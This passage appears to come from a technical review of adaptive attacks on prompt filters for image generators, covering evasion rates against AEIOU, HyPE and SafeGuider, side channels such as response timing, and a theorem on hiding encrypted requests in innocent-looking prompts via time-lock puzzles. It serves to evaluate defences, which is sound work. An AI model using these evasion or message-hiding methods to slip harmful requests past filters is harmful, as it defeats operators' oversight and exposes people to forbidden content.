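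Zhang and colleagues report results for Disciplined Diffusion only on existing prompt sets, although they present SneakyPrompt as a test against adaptive adversaries. They argue that an attack imitating benign prompts would be hard, but they didn't try one.

### What the attacker has access to

An ordinary user of a hosted service has query access, which means they can submit prompts and see the resulting pictures or refusals. Each attempt takes time and is visible to the operator.

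An attacker with a copy of the text encoder can do most of the search on their own computer, where the operator can't see it. This is realistic for Stable Diffusion, because anyone can download its encoder. If the attacker also has the detector, they can calculate the exact score of any candidate prompt and work out which changes would lower it.

Wang and colleagues tested AEIOU against both kinds of attacker. They describe the stronger one as having a copy of the encoder and knowing how AEIOU works, but still having to request images from the service. The attack uses AEIOU's score directly, so this attacker must also have the directions that AEIOU learned, or a good approximation of them. An operator could keep the directions secret, but secrecy doesn't protect someone who uses the published version of a detector, and the code for both HyPE and SafeGuider is public.

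### AEIOU and 100 target prompts

For the query test, Wang and colleagues used SneakyPrompt to search for versions of 100 openly harmful prompts that AEIOU would accept. For the stronger attacker, they used 100 target prompts and a version of MMA designed to keep each prompt's meaning while bringing AEIOU's score below the threshold. An attempt counted as successful only if Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a forbidden picture. Three people judged the pictures by majority vote, and a classifier judged them separately.

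In the table, the lower figure in each range comes from the people and the higher one from the classifier. For the stronger attacker, the last column gives the average similarity between successful prompts and their targets. Concept erasure means retraining the generator so it can no longer easily draw a subject.

| Defence | Success with query access | Success with a copy of the encoder | Similarity to target |
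|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter only | 46–48% | 75–79% | 0.932 |
| Concept erasure | 5–7% | 10–13% | 0.932 |
| AEIOU | 0% | 28–31% | 0.885 |
| AEIOU, retrained | 0% | 6–7% | 0.848 |
| AEIOU with concept erasure | 0% | 0% | – |

AEIOU clearly makes both attacks harder. But with only 100 targets, a measured success rate of 0% is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%. If each target had an independent 3% chance of success, an attacker who would accept any forbidden picture could try 100 different targets and have a 95% chance of getting at least one. At a success rate of 30%, ten targets would give a 97% chance.

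The 0% also applies to only one search program, SneakyPrompt. Wang and colleagues explain that it replaces just a few tokens, which isn't enough to hide the whole prompt's meaning from AEIOU. A program that rewrites the whole sentence might do better, but they didn't test one with query access.

Maljkovic and colleagues did test HyPE with query access, using the same paraphrasing program as for Latent Guard. The two columns on the right show the results when the program could rewrite a smaller or a larger part of each prompt:

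| Harmful prompts | Missed without paraphrasing | Missed, smaller rewrite | Missed, larger rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViSU | 2% | 33% | 42% |
| NSFW-56k | 1% | 27% | 32% |
| I2P subset | 34% | 51% | 65% |

HyPE still did better than the other detectors in this test. But these results show attackers can get many prompts past a detector without access to its internals. Maljkovic and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever HyPE accepted the prompt, and didn't check whether the paraphrases still produced harmful pictures, so the true attack success rates may be lower.

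Wang and colleagues also argue that AEIOU makes attacks harder to run, because the adapted version of MMA needs nearly 50 gigabytes of memory instead of less than 10. This would stop someone with an ordinary home computer, but not someone who can rent a machine with more memory.

### Retraining and concept erasure

Wang and colleagues took 25 prompts that had evaded AEIOU, added them to its training data with a weight of 50 each, and retrained it. The stronger attack's success rate then fell from 28–31% to 6–7%. They don't say whether they reran the attack on the retrained detector or only retested the earlier prompts.

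Whether the 25 prompts used for retraining came from the same 28 to 31 successes makes a large difference. If they did, only three to six successes would have been new to the retrained detector, and the other 25 would have been easy to catch because it had just been trained on them. The drop in average similarity from 0.885 to 0.848 is weak evidence of a fresh attack. A new search would have had to move further from the target prompts, but an average over six or seven prompts can easily change that much by chance.

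Even a fresh attack with the same program would have been a fairly easy test for the retrained detector. Retraining gave the 25 prompts as much weight as 1,250 ordinary ones, more than twice the number of harmful prompts in the original training set, so the detector may have learned to recognise the kind of text this program produces. The weighting could also have increased false alarms, but the published results for the retrained detector don't include a false positive rate.

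Adding concept erasure reduced the success rate to 0% even without retraining. Concept erasure alone cut MMA's success rate to about a sixth or a seventh of its original level. If it had stopped the same share of the prompts that got past AEIOU, four or five of the 100 attempts should still have succeeded. The difference may arise because prompts that evade AEIOU carry a weaker harmful meaning, which a generator altered by concept erasure is less able to draw.

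However, this attack was adapted only to AEIOU, not to concept erasure. Other attacks are designed for generators that have had a subject removed. When Qi and colleagues tested the same erasure method alone, the attack success rate was 85% for Ring-A-Bell's sexual prompts and 78% for P4D. A fairer test of the combination would use an attack designed to beat both defences at once.

### HyPE when the attacker knows everything

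Maljkovic and colleagues gave their strongest attacker the encoder and HyPE's boundary. They adapted MMA to look for prompts that stay similar to a harmful target, with a penalty for any distance beyond the boundary. The number λ sets the size of this penalty. At λ = 0 the attack ignores HyPE, and at λ = 1 it puts the most weight on evasion. They ran it on 1,000 prompts from ViSU:

| λ | Harmful prompts caught |
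|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 35% |
| 0.7 | 18% |
| 1 | 12% |

According to Maljkovic and colleagues, prompts that evade HyPE lose most of their harmful meaning. In the examples they give as evidence, as λ rises, the prompts contain fewer words related to the target and the pictures become less harmful.

But they didn't measure how many of the prompts that got past HyPE still produced harmful pictures. This matters most in the middle of the table. At λ = 0.5, HyPE missed 65% of the prompts. The attack success rate would be 13% if one in five of those still produced a harmful picture, but only 1.3% if one in fifty did. We can't tell from the examples which rate is closer to the truth.

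The search also ran for only ten iterations. Maljkovic and colleagues call this a worst-case scenario, which is fair in terms of the attacker's knowledge, but with more iterations an attacker might find prompts that keep more of their meaning and still get past HyPE.

### SafeGuider's low adaptive success rate

Qi and colleagues did count harmful pictures. They multiplied the share of P4D prompts that got past SafeGuider by the share of those that produced nudity. When the prompts were not adapted to the detector, the result was 0.46%.

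They first tried adding extra end-of-sequence tokens, an idea borrowed from attacks on language models. This made no difference. They then adapted MMA with a weight δ, which plays a similar role to λ:

| Goal of the attack | Got past SafeGuider | Of those, produced nudity | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content only (δ = 0) | 0.46% | 100% | 0.46% |
| Evasion only (δ = 1) | 7.34% | 13.33% | 0.98% |

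The highest overall success rate was 1.84%, when the attack weighted both goals equally. These percentages are consistent with a set of 218 prompts, so the best attack apparently succeeded on four of them.

Only 7.34% of prompts passed SafeGuider, but the attack's search seems to have been weak, so this figure may overstate the detector's robustness. SafeGuider accepts more than 99% of ordinary captions, so an attack that aims only to evade it could in principle turn any prompt into a harmless caption and pass nearly every time. The search may have got stuck, or it may have been able to change only part of each prompt. HyPE's developers got 88% of prompts past their own detector, even though their attack was also designed to preserve the prompts' meaning.

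P4D was also a favourable starting point for SafeGuider, because it consists of symbol-injection prompts, which SafeGuider detects best. SafeGuider missed 5.48% of the sexual I2P prompts, which weren't written to evade it. An adaptive attack that started with readable prompts would have been more informative.

Qi and colleagues also considered replacing the end-of-sequence embedding of a harmful prompt with a benign one. This gets past SafeGuider, but the result no longer corresponds to any text that a user could type. That rules out only this exact combination of embeddings, and a real prompt could still have an end-of-sequence embedding that looks benign and other token embeddings that lead the generator to a harmful picture.

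### How much meaning does evasion cost?

The papers on all three detectors suggest that attackers face a trade-off between evading detection and producing a harmful picture. A prompt needs a harmful meaning to produce such a picture, and the detector looks for that meaning.

How large this cost is depends on what the detector measures. Suppose a prompt's embedding is a vector x of length 10, and a detector flags the prompt if the part of x along some direction u is longer than 1. Here u has length 1. If a harmful prompt scores 3, the smallest change that gets it to the threshold is

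$$x' = x - (3-1)\,u$$

The cosine similarity between x and x′ is 0.98, so by this measure the meaning has hardly changed. If the generator relies on u to draw the forbidden content, this small change could still make the picture harmless. But if u only reflects a style that often accompanies harmful requests, the picture could stay just as harmful. An attacker also has to find words whose embedding is near x′, and such words may not exist.

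In Wang and colleagues' earlier experiment, weakening AEIOU's directions reduced the number of unsafe pictures, which suggests that those directions affect what the generator produces. The adaptive test is consistent with this. Fewer attempts succeeded against AEIOU than against a word filter, and the average similarity of successful prompts to their targets fell from 0.932 to 0.885.

But every prompt behind the 0.885 figure still produced a forbidden picture. The lower similarity means these prompts were less faithful to the original request, which might not matter to someone who wants any explicit picture rather than a particular scene.

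HyPE flags vectors that are too long, but a shorter vector can point in the same direction, so the geometry alone doesn't force an attacker to choose between evading detection and keeping the harmful meaning. Any such trade-off has to come from the encoder, which learned to give harmful captions longer vectors, so there may be few wordings with a harmful meaning and a short vector.

Researchers have found that attackers can make a language model's internal states look benign to a detector while the model still behaves harmfully. To find out whether the same is possible for a given image generator, researchers have to test it with pictures, as Wang and colleagues and Qi and colleagues did.

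### A theorem about fast filters

When a test finds no successful attack, a better search might still find one. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models, no fast prompt filter can work. More precisely, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompts apart. The proof assumes that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists.

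An attacker who knows the detector can start by hiding a message in choices that look random. Suppose innocent prompts ask for a kite in one of four colours over one of four landscapes, with every combination equally likely. Choosing a combination takes four random bits, which the attacker can replace with four bits of an encrypted message. The output of good encryption looks random, so the attacker's prompts look just like innocent ones. Longer prompts can hold longer messages.

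The model needs a key to decrypt the message, and the attacker hides this key in a time-lock puzzle. Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a long time to solve. One version asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where n is the product of two prime numbers. Without knowing the primes, the only known way is to start with r and square it t times in a row, keeping the remainder after division by n each time. Extra computers don't help, because each step needs the result of the previous one.

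Someone who knows the prime factors of n can take a shortcut. For n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, squaring r ten times modulo n gives 16. Knowing that 77 = 7 × 11, they can instead divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, keep the remainder of 4, and calculate 2⁴ = 16. In a real puzzle, n is far too large to factor and t is large enough to keep a fast filter from finishing.

The model in the proof is built to recover the hidden bits, solve the puzzle, decrypt the request and carry it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one. With unlimited time, it could solve the puzzle and tell them apart, so the limit is computing time. When distributions overlap, by contrast, the filter lacks the information it needs to separate the prompts.

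The theorem depends on several conditions:

- The innocent prompts must be varied. If a service accepted only a short list of fixed prompts, there would be little room for a hidden message, and a filter could simply check the list.
- The model must be able to find and solve the puzzle. The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model is like this.
- The filter must have much less computing time than the model, and it can't have full access to the model's internals when it checks a prompt.

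Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They cite the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts. However, that flaw was already in the contracts, whereas someone would have to build this one into a model. The risk is more realistic for an operator who downloads a generator from a source they don't trust.

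For existing image generators, the theorem is mainly a reason not to expect a general guarantee. Stable Diffusion learned to draw from captions, and there is no reason to think that this taught it to decode secret messages or do long calculations with exact numbers. AEIOU and SafeGuider are much faster than the generator, so they meet the theorem's condition on computing time. They use the generator's own text encoder, but this wouldn't help if a generator were specially built to solve the puzzle after encoding the text.

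The main theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues prove two further results that cover filters that run longer, including any with a practical running time. Both require a model that cooperates with attackers, either by sharing a secret key with them or by having a public key they can use to encrypt requests.

They also extend the result to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them, as SafeGuider does. That version depends on a watermark (a hidden mark in generated text) that survives the filter's edits.

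Checking the output avoids the problem if harm is easy to recognise. Ball and colleagues prove that output filters can fail too, even with more computing time than the model. The proof covers only outputs whose harm is hard to detect, such as a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Nudity and gore are usually visible in the finished picture, however the prompt was worded. Image classifiers still make many mistakes, but the theorem doesn't show that those mistakes are unavoidable.

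### Returning an edited picture instead of a refusal

An operator can also try to make the search harder by giving attackers less information. Zhang and colleagues argue that Disciplined Diffusion does this by returning an edited picture instead of a refusal.

This is plausible, but they didn't measure it. A direct test would run the same search program against two versions of the system, one that refuses flagged prompts and one that returns edited pictures, and compare how many attempts each attack needs.

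Edited pictures still give attackers some feedback. Zhang and colleagues write that attackers use harmful details in generated images to guide their search. A visible edit may even reveal more than a refusal would, because it shows what the system flagged.

Response time could also reveal whether a prompt was flagged. Disciplined Diffusion searches for harmful regions only in response to flagged prompts, and the search adds many decoding steps. An operator could hide the difference by delaying every response, but harmless requests would then take longer too.

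The AEIOU tests suggest that a detector's quality matters more than whether it refuses prompts. SneakyPrompt succeeded on 46–48% of targets against a word filter but on none against AEIOU, although both refused the prompts they flagged. Withholding feedback does little against an attacker who has both the encoder and the detector.

It also has a drawback for honest users. If a harmless prompt triggers a false alarm, the user receives an altered picture and may not know why.
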